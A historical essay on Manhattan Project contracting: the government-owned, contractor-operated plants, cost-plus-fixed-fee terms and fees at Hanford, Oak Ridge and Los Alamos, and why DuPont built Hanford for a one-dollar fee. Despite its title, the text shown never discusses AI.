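# Manhattan Project Contracts with DuPont, Union Carbide and the University of California, and What They Imply for AI

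## The project, its three main sites and the contractors who ran them

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 to 1946 through a branch of its Corps of Engineers, the Manhattan District, which acquired the land, paid for the plants and signed the contracts. But most of the people in the plants worked for private companies or universities. The chemical firm DuPont made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Union Carbide, also a chemical firm, and Tennessee Eastman ran the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010).

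### Why the bomb needed factories

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron splits a heavy nucleus into two roughly equal parts, the split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. For an explosion, this chain reaction has to run on fast neutrons, and very few materials can sustain such a reaction.

Natural uranium cannot sustain such a reaction because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238. The isotope that can, uranium-235, makes up only about one part in 140. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Enriched uranium contains a larger share of uranium-235, and in 1940 nobody knew how to produce it in quantity. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate them, and every method of separation had to exploit the slight difference in their weight.

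One method sent a stream of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more. A single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. Another method, gaseous diffusion, pushed a uranium gas against a porous barrier that lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily, and repeated the step many times. The barrier had to resist corrosion and contain millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch. By November 1942 the Columbia University group working on diffusion had still not produced any uranium-235.

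Plutonium offered a way to avoid separating uranium isotopes. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist at Berkeley, identified this man-made element in February 1941, and by May he had shown that one of its isotopes was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Plutonium forms when the plentiful uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a pile, the wartime word for a nuclear reactor. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them by ordinary chemical means, which looked simpler and cheaper than separating isotopes. But in the summer of 1942 no pile had yet worked, and Seaborg's team isolated its first pure sample of plutonium, a microscopic one, only in August. The first working pile, built under a grandstand at the University of Chicago, sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942 at a power of half a watt. Gosling estimates that the chemical separation then had to be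 scaled up from laboratory to plant by a factor on the order of a billion.

Nobody could price this work in advance. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a bomb would take between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million. The cost estimate left out plutonium and the bomb laboratory, so it can't be compared directly with the final $2.2 billion. But the fifty-fold range in the amount of uranium-235 needed suggests how much uncertainty a company would have faced in bidding on the work.

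### From civilian scientists to the Army

Until the middle of 1942, the effort to build a bomb was a civilian research program, and university laboratories did most of the work. From June 1941 the program belonged to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a new federal agency whose director, Vannevar Bush, reported directly to President Roosevelt. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and not to move to production without asking him again.

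By May 1942 Bush had decided that production planning could wait no longer. His section leaders considered four ways of making bomb material: gaseous diffusion, the magnetic method, the centrifuge and the plutonium pile. They could not tell which was best, and on 23 May they recommended pushing all four toward full production at once. That meant building several large industrial plants in secret. The Corps of Engineers had the construction experience, and putting the work under one of the armed services would help with security. Bush negotiated an arrangement in which the Army took over process development, procurement of materials, engineering design and site selection, with about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. His office kept university research and pilot-plant studies, with about $30 million.

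The Army established the Manhattan District on 13 August 1942 under Colonel James C. Marshall, who set up his headquarters in New York City. Marshall was cautious and held off buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once, and the project struggled to get priority for scarce materials. Vannevar Bush and the Army agreed to put another officer in charge of the whole effort. On 17 September the Army appointed Colonel Leslie R. Groves, an engineer whose previous work included building the Pentagon, and six days later it promoted him to brigadier general. Within two days of taking over, Groves moved to acquire the Tennessee land and secured a higher priority rating.

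In November 1942 Groves and his superiors dropped the centrifuge and moved the three remaining methods toward full-scale plants, largely skipping the pilot stage that manufacturers normally insist on. Roosevelt approved the program on 28 December.

That left open who would build and run the plants. In a passage of his memoir reposted by the blog Isegoria, Groves recalled that in October 1942 several scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the University of Chicago laboratory behind the plutonium work, offered to design and build the plutonium plant themselves. They told him they could do it without delay if they had fifty to a hundred junior engineers and draftsmen. A private company, or perhaps the Civil Service, could then operate it. Groves thought the idea absurd, and pointed out that construction of the plant employed 45,000 people at its peak. He was writing after the fact and had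 won the argument, but the anecdote shows that direct government operation was at least considered.

### What government-owned, contractor-operated means

Groves chose an arrangement the War Department called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). The government owns the site, equipment and product. The operating contractor, a private firm or a university, supplies the workforce and daily management.

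The two obvious alternatives put ownership and operation in the same hands. In a government-owned, government-operated plant, federal employees do the work, as they did at the Army's old arsenals. This gives officials the most direct control, but they have to hire under civil-service rules and can use only the industrial expertise they manage to recruit. In a contractor-owned, contractor-operated plant, the usual arrangement for defense suppliers, the firm invests its own capital and sells the government what it makes. The public avoids the cost of building the factory, but is left without one if the firm no longer wants the work.

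A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement separates ownership from operation. The firm provides its engineers and managers without risking its capital, and the government keeps the plant whatever the firm does next. The weakness is that the government depends on an operator that may understand the plant far better than the government does.

The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body, made wide use of a similar arrangement at the same time. It financed factories and kept title to them, but leased them to private operators who could buy them after the war. By the war's end it owned between 10 and 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity, according to the policy journal American Affairs, which treats its leases as an origin of today's GOCO model. The purchase option matters because a company leasing an aluminum smelter could expect to own a useful business one day,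 whereas the government had strong reasons to keep a plutonium plant.

### The ordnance plants of 1940

The Army's use of government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plants began with gunpowder, before the Manhattan Project. The National Council on Public History's *American World War II Home Front Heritage City Criteria Essays* (2025) describes government ownership with private operation as the most important method of building wartime factories.

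Army planners between the wars based their plans for a large war on three assumptions, according to Gaither and Kane's *The World War II Ordnance Department's Government-Owned Contractor-Operated (GOCO) Industrial Facilities* (1995). The first was that the Army's six arsenals could make only four or five percent of the ordnance needed, so private industry would have to make most of it. The second was that no private factory existed for many items, so somebody would have to build new ones. The third was that no company would want to pay for a plant that would probably lose its whole market when the fighting stopped, so the government would almost inevitably have to own the new plants.

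On 1 July 1940, after the fall of France, Washington approved $436 million for new munitions facilities. On 17 July the Army's Ordnance Department signed contract W-ORD-458 with DuPont for a smokeless-powder plant at Charlestown, Indiana. This was the program's first contract for a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant. The government repaid DuPont's costs and added a fixed fee, as it later did under the bomb contracts. DuPont began construction in late August, produced its first lot of powder in May 1941, and finished the plant a year later. At its peak the plant made nearly a million pounds of powder a day.

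DuPont was a natural choice because it had made gunpowder since the beginning of the nineteenth century and had built and run a powder plant in Virginia during the First World War. It later managed a second plant for the Army near Memphis, which it had started building in June 1940 under a private contract with British and French buyers. Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Chickasaw Ordnance Works* dates the US government's acquisition of that plant to May 1941, while Gaither and Kane date it to February 1942. Either way, DuPont was operating two government powder plants before Groves approached it about plutonium.

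Other operators had never made munitions. Joint Munitions Command's *History of the Ammunition Industrial Base* (2010), an official Army account, lists Coca-Cola, Quaker Oats and Eastman Kodak among them, and explains that the Army valued their experience in mass production and management more than knowledge of explosives. Eastman Kodak was the parent company of Tennessee Eastman, which Groves later hired at Oak Ridge.

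The usual count is 77 GOCO ammunition plants running at the wartime peak, though other sources give slightly higher figures. Joint Munitions Command reports that 84 plants were built out of 112 authorized. Gaither and Kane write that Indiana, Illinois and Ohio had six plants each and together held nearly 23 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 78.

DuPont designed, built and ran the Indiana plant because the Chief of Ordnance had signed the contract in defiance of a new procedure under which a separate Army office would choose the builders. He then accepted the procedure, and Gaither and Kane call the plant the only munitions project of the war for which one contractor was solely responsible from construction through operation. At the neighboring Hoosier Ordnance Plant, a Detroit firm did the design, a partnership of four companies did the construction, and a subsidiary of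 the tire maker Goodyear ran the finished works. Groves used both arrangements in the bomb project, giving DuPont the whole job at Hanford and dividing the work at Oak Ridge.

The precedent had limits. When the Army hired an operator for a powder plant, its arsenals could supply blueprints, shop layouts and tested processes, and its inspectors knew what good powder looked like. Groves could use the same legal form and draw on two years of practice with it, but no arsenal could provide similar help with plutonium or enriched uranium, which neither the government nor its contractors had ever made.

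### The sites and their operators

The table lists the five most important operations, with only the contractors that ran them. In several cases, other firms designed or built the plant.

| Site | Plant or laboratory | Task | Operating contractor | Wartime dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Three production piles and two chemical separation plants | Making plutonium | DuPont | Construction from March 1943; first pile started September 1944 |
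| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | K-25 | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion | Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, a subsidiary of Union Carbide | Site work from June 1943; main building begun September 1943 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Y-12 | Enriching uranium by the magnetic method | Tennessee Eastman | Groundbreaking February 1943; first enriched samples by the end of February 1944 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Clinton pilot pile, at the area code-named X-10 | Trial production of plutonium | University of Chicago | Groundbreaking February 1943; university agreed to operate it in March 1943 |
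| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapons laboratory | Designing the bombs | University of California | Founded spring 1943 |

Oak Ridge, officially the Clinton Engineer Works, covered 59,000 acres of ridges and valleys west of Knoxville. Planners first expected a town of about 13,000 people, but by September 1945 it had 75,000. Gosling writes that at the end of the war the works was using one-seventh of the electric power produced in the United States. The plants stood in separate valleys, partly for security and partly to contain any explosion.

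The plutonium plant was originally planned for Oak Ridge too, but the site had too little room and spare power, and it was too close to Knoxville in case a pile failed. In December 1942 one of Groves's officers and two DuPont engineers toured the West and settled on Hanford, a dry, thinly populated stretch of the Columbia River near hydroelectric power. The government set out to acquire about 428,000 acres, and some 1,500 residents had to leave. By December 1946, Hanford had cost more than $348 million.

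The pilot pile stayed at Oak Ridge. DuPont designed and built it, then asked the Chicago scientists to run it. Compton resisted. He was short of technical staff, and his scientists already complained that their laboratory was becoming a subsidiary of DuPont. He gave in because DuPont did not have enough expertise to operate a pile on its own, and the university's administration backed him in early March 1943. The University of Chicago then ran the industrial pilot plant, more than 400 miles from its campus, for a company that would use the results elsewhere.

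The Manhattan District continued for more than a year after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to take over the whole enterprise, and the District's official history dates the transfer of its activities to 31 December 1946 (Manhattan District, 1947). The commission kept title to the fissile material and the plants and continued to hire companies and universities to run the plants, so an arrangement devised to make gunpowder quickly became the standard structure of the American nuclear complex.

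## Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and what each contractor was paid

The government owned the bomb plants, and the Army mainly used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts to pay the firms that designed and ran them. Under such a contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee that both sides agree on in advance and that does not rise with those costs.

### Why nobody could name a price

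A fixed price works when both sides know roughly what the contractor will deliver, which they did not for K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. On 10 December 1942 the project's Military Policy Committee authorized Groves to arrange for a plant of 4,600 stages, each enriching the uranium slightly. The goal was one kilogram of uranium-235 a day at 90 percent concentration. Groves assigned the design work to an engineering firm, the M. W. Kellogg Company, which set up a subsidiary called Kellex for the job.

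If Kellogg had quoted a price in December 1942, it would have been for a different plant from the one that was built. In August 1943 the Army decided on a plant that would enrich uranium only to 36.6 percent, and the main plant eventually had 2,892 stages. In March 1945 the Army added an annex, K-27, with another 540 stages. According to the Manhattan District's history, designers often had to make important decisions before they had complete data on the equipment and materials.

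A firm can still quote a price for uncertain work if it adds a large enough allowance for surprises. *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts* (Roser, 1984) explains that many firms in the First World War refused to bid a lump sum for war production, and those that did often added exorbitant allowances for contingencies. The government then paid these allowances even when the problems they covered didn't occur.

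Other wartime military projects besides the bomb also avoided fixed prices. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts made up almost three-fourths of the value of the Navy's construction contracts in the Second World War. The Navy used them to do important work faster than its peacetime lump-sum procedures allowed, according to a history from the Navy Department Library.

### Why the fee had to be fixed

During the First World War the government often used cost-plus-percentage-of-cost contracts instead. These repaid the contractor's costs and added a percentage of them as profit, so a firm on a 10 percent contract earned ten cents more for every extra dollar it spent. The contracts persuaded inexperienced companies to take on unfamiliar work, and war production rose rapidly. But in July 1917 a conference of government departments concluded that they also tempted contractors to inflate their own costs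 and those of their subcontractors. Between the wars, Roser writes, Congress considered about 200 bills and resolutions on war profits. Yet apart from a 1918 ban covering housing, it did not outlaw percentage contracts until 1940.

An act of 2 July 1940 barred percentage contracts from the Army's new munitions program but allowed cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts when the Secretary of War considered them necessary (U.S. Congress, 1940). The act also let the Secretary run the new plants with government personnel or hire qualified manufacturers to run them, so Congress had accepted both approaches two years before Groves chose between them.

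After Pearl Harbor, Congress repeated its ban on percentage fees in the First War Powers Act. *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) then allowed the War Department to sign contracts under that act without advertising or competitive bidding, but not to pay percentage fees. Where no other legal limit applied, a fixed fee could not exceed 7 percent of the estimated cost, excluding the fee itself. Because the limit was based on the estimate, an overrun did not raise it, but a contractor had a reason to argue for a high estimate at the start.

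Officials and courts then had to decide how far the ban reached. The construction firm Day and Zimmerman, which held a fixed-fee contract with the War Department, had hired a subcontractor on percentage terms for about $150,000. In March 1942 the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, ruled that the ban also covered subcontracts, because prime contractors could otherwise evade it. The ruling mattered for projects like K-25, where the main contractors passed much of the work to other firms.

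The Supreme Court read the ban more narrowly in *Muschany v. United States* (1945). The War Department had promised an agent 5 percent of the purchase price for obtaining options on 18,000 acres in Missouri, where it planned a munitions plant, so the agent earned more when the land cost more. A majority found no violation because the government knew the exact price of each parcel when it accepted the option. The Court understood Congress to have banned a percentage of future costs that were still unknown when the government became bound to pay them. The ban is still law, in the U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* section.

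### From the first letter to the final settlement

A full contract needed a description of the work and an estimate of its cost. The Army often had neither, so it first issued a letter contract, a short preliminary agreement that let work and payment begin. Kellogg received one for K-25 on 14 December 1942, four days after the committee's decision. Negotiating the full contract took a long time because a realistic estimate required a preliminary analysis of the whole project. When the two sides signed, they made the contract effective from the date of the letter.

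Harshaw Chemical, which supplied uranium hexafluoride to Oak Ridge, waited less time for its full contract. Its letter contract is dated 5 January 1944 and its full contract 27 May 1944, according to a Department of Energy list of documents.

Settling the fixed fee late could undermine it. Once the contractor has done much of the work, both sides know many of the actual costs, and a fee that reflects those costs starts to resemble a percentage of them. Roser discusses letter contracts under the heading of after-the-fact pricing for this reason.

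Kellogg's full contract covered research, engineering, procurement and consulting. It set the fee for an estimated 30 months of service, with an equitable adjustment if the work ran longer. Kellogg did not have to guarantee that the plant would work.

In the simplest form of reimbursement, a contractor pays its workers and suppliers and then claims the money back. The K-25 equipment was so expensive that Kellogg asked for relief from paying up front, and the government agreed to buy much of it directly. Kellex handled the technical side of these purchases, including inspection and tests, for the contracting officer, the official who could legally bind the government and approve costs. Suppliers usually shipped the equipment straight to the construction site.

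The government could also pay in advance. In 1940 Congress had capped advances at 30 percent of the contract price, but Roosevelt's 1941 order allowed any percentage after careful scrutiny. Advances were valuable because they reduced contractors' need to borrow, and courts had not treated loan interest as a reimbursable cost under the percentage contracts of the First World War.

Those older cases also show why the contracting officer's approval mattered. One contractor recovered the cost of sending employees around the country to find labor and hurry deliveries, because government officials had approved the practice. Another could not recover the premiums on public liability insurance that the contracting officer had neither required nor approved. The contracting officer also had to approve salaries on the Kellogg contract. The Army expected Kellex to need unusually well-qualified people,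 so it agreed to repay salaries above the War Department's usual limit for top executives in New York. The usual limit still applied at the plant site.

Auditors checked what the contractor had spent. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9127* (1942) designated the agencies that could inspect defense contractors' plants and audit their books, to prevent unreasonable profits and waste. The Army had its own manual for cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, the War Department's *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-A-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1945), issued under a policy dating from May 1942.

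When a contract was terminated early, the contractor could still have unpaid bills, half-finished goods and commitments to its own suppliers. Roosevelt's 1941 order let the War Department settle the resulting claims by agreement. Congress's *Contract Settlement Act of 1944* set common rules for terminated war contracts, including provisions on interim financing and leftover inventory.

### A worked example

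Suppose both sides expect a plant to cost $100 million, the government does not change the work, and any fixed price includes a profit of 7 percent. The table compares the contractor's profit under four contracts if the plant ends up costing $200 million or $80 million.

| Contract | Profit if the plant costs $80 million | Profit at $100 million | Profit at $200 million | Government pays at $200 million |
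|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $107 million | $27 million | $7 million | Loss of $93 million | $107 million |
| Fee of 7 percent of actual cost | $5.6 million | $7 million | $14 million | $214 million |
| Fixed fee of $7 million | $7 million | $7 million | $7 million | $207 million |
| Fixed fee of one dollar | $1 | $1 | $1 | $200,000,001 |

All the contracts except the last produce the same profit if the estimate is right. If *E* is the estimated cost and *C* the actual cost, the profits under the first three are 1.07*E* − *C*, 0.07*C* and 0.07*E*. Each extra dollar of cost therefore lowers the fixed-price contractor's profit by a dollar, raises the percentage contractor's by seven cents, and leaves a fixed-fee contractor's unchanged, whether the fee is $7 million or one dollar.

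After an overrun, the fixed price looks like the best deal for the government only if the contractor can absorb a $93 million loss and finish the plant. A company that expects to earn $7 million has little reason to accept that risk.

In practice, the government often changed the work. Roser cites a later ruling by a military contract appeals board that a fixed fee can change only when the scope or nature of the work changes. Under that rule, a contractor can ask for a higher fee if a plant's cost doubles because the Army ordered a larger one, but not if it doubles because the original plant proved harder to build.

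The two causes are hard to separate while the design is still changing. At K-25, Kellogg's fee was based on a 30-month period that ended in June 1945, less than three months after the Army authorized the K-27 annex.

### The contractors' fees

The terms of these contracts are better documented than the amounts paid. Kellogg's fee for the Kellex work was a fixed dollar sum, which the Under Secretary of War approved after negotiation. The Manhattan District later estimated that the design, engineering and procurement of K-25 would cost about $275 million. Roosevelt's general limit of 7 percent would have allowed a fee of up to about $19 million on an estimate of that size, but this ceiling is a poor guide to what Kellogg actually received.

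Secondary accounts put Carbide's fee for operating K-25 at $75,000 a month, with a later increase, but the figure is unconfirmed. The initial rate comes to $900,000 a year, which would have reached the 7 percent limit only if the estimated cost of running the plant was as low as about $13 million a year. It is also less than 0.2 percent of the total cost of the K-25 project, which passed $500 million by the middle of 1946 according to the Manhattan District. That comparison makes the fee look smaller than it was, because most of the money went into designing and building the plant, and Carbide was paid only to run it.

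Tennessee Eastman's fee at Y-12, the magnetic separation plant, reportedly followed a scale that rose with the number of production units in operation. The company would have earned more by running a larger plant, but not by running the same plant at greater expense. The difference matters legally because a fee that rises with costs can break the ban on percentage contracting. Roser describes a later case in which the Agency for International Development, the US foreign aid agency, paid contractors a management fee that rose in steps with their monthly costs. The agency called these steps fixed fees, but government auditors concluded that the arrangement broke the ban.

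The University of California received an overhead allowance for Los Alamos. Overhead is an institution's general expenses, such as accounting and administration, that it cannot easily assign to one project. An allowance that only covers those expenses leaves the university no better off, while a larger one is in effect a fee. Roser notes that overhead can violate the ban if the government pays it as a predetermined percentage of costs that the contractor controls.

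DuPont's fee for Hanford was one dollar. The site cost more than $348 million, and a 7 percent fee on an estimate of that size would have been about $24 million.

### No reward for saving

A fixed fee removes the reward for overspending, but it does not reward saving. In the worked example, a contractor that finds a way to build the plant for $80 million saves the government $20 million and earns nothing extra. Its engineers may prefer the more expensive design if it is safer or easier to run. The wartime law article *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War* argued that producers' profit rates should depend on their skill in reducing costs.

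Later federal rules allowed a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, which does roughly that. The two sides agree on a target cost and a target fee. The fee rises if the work costs less than the target and falls if it costs more, within an agreed minimum and maximum. If the contractor in the example kept 20 cents of each dollar saved, it would earn $11 million for the $80 million plant instead of $7 million. But this requires a credible target, and nobody could have given Groves one for K-25 in December 1942.

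The US government still worries about weak cost control. On 30 April 2026 President Trump made fixed-price contracts the default for federal procurement, and officials must justify other types in writing, according to WNJ's *President Orders Fixed-Price Contracts as Preferred Method in Federal Procurement*. The order favors fixed prices because they encourage contractors to control their costs, according to a summary by the law firm Covington.

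The Manhattan District had to rely on other pressures. Audit is the best documented, since the rules survive. An auditor can find out whether a contractor spent the money and whether the contract allowed the expense. It is much harder to tell whether a different design would have cost half as much, especially when no similar plant exists. Close supervision did not satisfy the government's auditors in the foreign aid case either. They objected to the incentive even though the agency argued that its staff had watched the contractors closely and that the contractors had little control over their costs.

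Reputation may have helped restrain costs. Supporters of cost-plus contracts in the First World War argued that the government could choose firms for their record rather than their price, and that a firm with a secure profit could concentrate on speed and quality. This argument suits a fixed fee better than the percentage contracts they were defending, because a fixed fee gives the firm no reason to increase costs. But these supporters were not neutral, and Roser does not measure how much reputation restrained costs.

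Urgency encouraged contractors to finish, but not to economize. A technical journal of the First World War told its readers that an emergency was no time for bargain hunting. Groves made a similar choice when he largely skipped pilot plants to save time. Unlike a monthly operating fee, a fixed fee for a whole job gives the contractor some reason to finish early, since it can then move its engineers to other paid work.

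The Army could also move work from one contractor to another. On 1 February 1945 it transferred responsibility for Columbia University's diffusion laboratories to Carbide by modifying Carbide's existing contract. This does not show that the Army moved work to punish high costs. Replacing the operator of a plant like K-25 would have been much harder, because the new firm would have had to learn a process that only the old one had run.

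## Why DuPont worked for one dollar

DuPont took on the Hanford plant for its costs plus one dollar, a decision Groves attributed to patriotism. Walter S. Carpenter, DuPont's wartime president, agreed in a 1965 interview (the Nuclear Museum's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*) that duty was the main reason, but added that the token fee was "not entirely unselfish".

### From a design job to the whole plant

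DuPont joined the plutonium project in stages, at first without knowing its purpose. In August and September 1942 it lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago at the request of the Corps of Engineers, which told the company only that the work had great military importance. On 3 October it signed a letter contract to help design a semi-works, a plant between laboratory and factory size, for recovering the plutonium. DuPont still did not know how the project would make plutonium or why anyone wanted it, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which the government and the company drew up in September 1943. Gosling describes the October agreement more broadly, as one to design and build the separation plant.

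Groves wanted DuPont to do much more. The Army had hired Stone and Webster to engineer and build the whole project, but by October the work had become too scattered and complicated for one company. Groves concluded that only DuPont could design, build and operate the plutonium plant. Compton agreed at once but warned that some of his scientists in Chicago would object, especially to DuPont, which was a symbol of big business. His staff had nearly rebelled in June when he proposed bringing in any industrial firm.

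Groves gave DuPont's executives three military arguments, according to the memoir excerpts in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025). He said that Germany and its allies might soon be making plutonium or uranium-235, that the only known defense against an atomic weapon was the fear of retaliation in kind, and that an American bomb, if it came in time, would shorten the war and save tens of thousands of American lives. The executives replied that even in their own field they would not design a large plant without long laboratory research followed by a semi-works plant. Nylon had taken them years, and its process was simple compared with the one Groves was proposing.

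The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* places Groves's meeting with DuPont's executive committee in September. The 1943 memorandum, written much closer to the events, dates DuPont's first knowledge of the plutonium work to November. That month a DuPont team spent three days reviewing the research at Chicago and reported "obvious grave difficulties but no apparent fatal obstacles", provided that future experiments went well.

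The government then asked DuPont to take on large-scale production. DuPont had learned in Chicago that other groups were working on two rival ways to make bomb material, and it suggested that the government compare all three before committing to plutonium. The government set up a five-member committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at MIT, and borrowed three of the members from DuPont. One of the other two fell ill, so three of the four people who toured the laboratories were DuPont employees. They were helping to judge a project that their employer might have to build. It is hard to say which way this would have biased them, since DuPont was reluctant to take the job, but Groves, according to Gosling, had put them on the committee to draw the company in.

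One of the three was Crawford Greenewalt, a chemical engineer who later became DuPont's president. He saw the first pile run on 2 December while passing through Chicago on his way back from Berkeley. The test did not decide the matter for him. He later said that if it had failed, the scientists would have found some way to try again.

After the committee reported in December, the government asked DuPont a second time. The company again pointed to its lack of experience, but the government insisted. On 16 December DuPont's executive committee decided to design, build and operate the plant, and the company signed a letter contract on 21 December.

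The board of directors also had to approve. According to Groves, the directors found papers face down on the table, and Carpenter told them that the project could seriously damage or even destroy the company and that anyone who wished could read the papers before voting. Nobody turned them over, which Groves called a display of real patriotism. When an interviewer asked Carpenter about the papers in 1965, he could not remember them and remarked that DuPont's board did not usually go in for such dramatics. He did remember the board approving without further discussion, but he explained this by saying that a board of about thirty people tends to go along with its officers if it has confidence in them. About nine executives had known the details and made the decision.

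### The terms

DuPont said it was reluctant because it already had as much war work as its organization could comfortably handle and had no experience in nuclear physics. Both reasons appear in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the government released in August 1945, and both were reasonable. The company was building and running several large government plants, and much of the output of its commercial plants was also going to the war. Its scientists were mostly chemists. The planned plant was meant to make about a pound of plutonium a day, but by September 1943 the world had produced only about four-millionths of a pound in total.

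DuPont asked for no profit and no patent rights, but it wanted the fullest possible protection against losses. The government agreed to repay all of DuPont's costs and to assume the unusual hazards of the work. The contract also provided allowances for DuPont's administrative and general expenses. The company calculated these by its normal accounting methods, outside accountants audited them, and DuPont had to return whatever it had not spent. If the accounting was accurate, the overhead payments concealed no profit, but they meant that DuPont's head office did not have to subsidize Hanford.

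Salaries mattered almost as much. The engineers DuPont lent to Chicago in summer 1942 had gone onto the payroll of the university, which could not match the company's pay and benefits. Industry then paid 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the government or a university for similar work. Under the new contract, DuPont's staff remained its employees at company pay, and the government reimbursed DuPont. Managers who moved to a desert in Washington State therefore kept their income and seniority. The contract also allowed DuPont to leave nine months after the war ended.

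DuPont refused all profit, but its contract still included a fee of one dollar. In the memoir excerpts in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), Groves says the dollar was there for "purely legal reasons" but does not name the law. Two general rules make a nominal payment sensible. American contract law normally requires each side to give something of value in exchange for the other's promise, and federal law restricted the government's power to accept voluntary services. A one-dollar fee also let the Army use its standard cost-plus-fixed-fee form.

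### Giving up the patents

Carpenter asked for a contract under which DuPont would receive no patent rights, and the Army redrafted its letter accordingly. No contractor could have expected to own the basic inventions of atomic energy anyway, because Roosevelt had directed in the summer of 1942 that the government should control the project through patents as far as possible.

But contractors often kept some rights outside the atomic field. The Manhattan District had four standard kinds of contract. A company that adapted its normal products for the project, or that built and ran plants using its established skills, could keep at least the sole license for uses outside the project. If the work needed more research and more secret information from the government, the company kept at least a nonexclusive license. Such a license could have been valuable to a chemical company whose engineers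 were developing pumps, corrosion-resistant metals and remote-controlled equipment.

DuPont's Hanford contract left out even that. The company also refused to take responsibility for reporting inventions or do the work of a patent attorney. Before its employees signed a patent application, it wanted a representative of the University of Chicago to state formally that the invention was theirs and not a Chicago scientist's. DuPont seems to have been trying to avoid arguments with physicists who already distrusted it. Its other contracts with the Manhattan District contained the ordinary patent clauses, so the renunciation applied only to Hanford.

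General Electric, another project contractor, by contrast insisted in three of its contracts on keeping title to any invention that was not important to the project, subject to a government license. It later accepted the standard clauses in those three contracts, though some of its production contracts kept the company's own version.

### The merchants of death

DuPont's experience after the First World War helps explain its behavior. During that war it had supplied about 1.5 billion pounds of gunpowder, 40 percent of what the Allies used, and had earned large profits. In 1934 the popular book *Merchants of Death* accused the arms industry of promoting war for money. That same year, a Senate committee led by Gerald Nye of North Dakota began investigating munitions makers, and it questioned members of the du Pont family in public. The committee found little evidence that arms makers had plotted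 to bring about the war, but DuPont kept its reputation as a "merchant of death."

Carpenter thought the accusation absurd, because war disrupts the normal business of a company like DuPont, but he expected to hear it again. Critics could easily have attacked the company for taking a large fee to help build the most destructive weapon of the war, but they had very little to attack in a fee of one dollar.

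The inquiry also made DuPont careful about its files. Kenneth Nichols, district engineer of the Manhattan District under Groves, recalled in an interview published by Manhattan Project Voices that the company wanted copies of the documents that gave the Army legal authority to sign its contracts, a request he connected to the inquiry. His office checked and found that its authority was not good enough to satisfy DuPont. On 17 April 1944 the Under Secretary of War gave Groves essentially the full contracting powers of the Secretary, backdated to 1 September 1942. Nichols said that the District had by then been operating for almost two years without finding out what authority it had.

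When Groves was preparing the District's official history, DuPont sent him corrections. It wanted the history to show that it had entered the project step by step, and that it had done so because Groves and Roosevelt's advisers had convinced it of the national need. The 1943 memorandum, written for the contract itself, likewise records each time the government asked and DuPont hesitated. The reluctance was probably real, since Greenewalt, Groves and Carpenter all described it. But much of the written evidence comes from documents that DuPont had a reason to shape, and these probably make it look more reluctant and less self-interested than it was.

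### Patriotism and protection

Groves believed that DuPont's executives accepted mainly because a bomb would save American lives. Greenewalt said that accepting became a patriotic duty once the company had the President's assurance that the work was important. Carpenter said that refusing was unthinkable for an American company with DuPont's history.

The contract covered DuPont's costs and protected it against loss. These terms removed reasons to refuse the work, but they don't explain why DuPont accepted it, since the company could have avoided every risk more simply by staying out. DuPont also gave up the time of some of its best engineers, which no overhead allowance could make up for. Greenewalt and the designers at the Wilmington headquarters could have been working on other war contracts that paid a fee, or on products to sell after the war.

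Patriotism does not fully explain why DuPont worked for one dollar at Hanford. The company was presumably just as patriotic in 1940, when it took a fixed fee for the Indiana powder plant. Fear of the "merchants of death" label does not fully explain it either, because DuPont had earned that label by making gunpowder and still took a fee for the powder plant.

Hanford was more dangerous than the powder plants. Carpenter called the conceivable losses "cataclysmic" and believed they could have wiped out the entire company. He also linked them to the fee, saying they had some bearing on the terms DuPont proposed. A company that asks the government to bear unlimited losses is in a weak position to ask for a profit as well, so giving up the profit made DuPont's request for protection much easier to grant. On this reading, the one-dollar fee was partly a bargaining move, and a good one, because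 DuPont gave up perhaps several million dollars to remove a risk to the whole firm.

On 31 December 1942, ten days after DuPont signed for Hanford, Greenewalt wrote in his diary that the company should not operate the pilot plant in Tennessee. If the University of Chicago ran it, DuPont could train its operators there and leave the liability with someone else. Avoiding liability was therefore one of DuPont's reasons for wanting the university in charge, along with its shortage of nuclear expertise.

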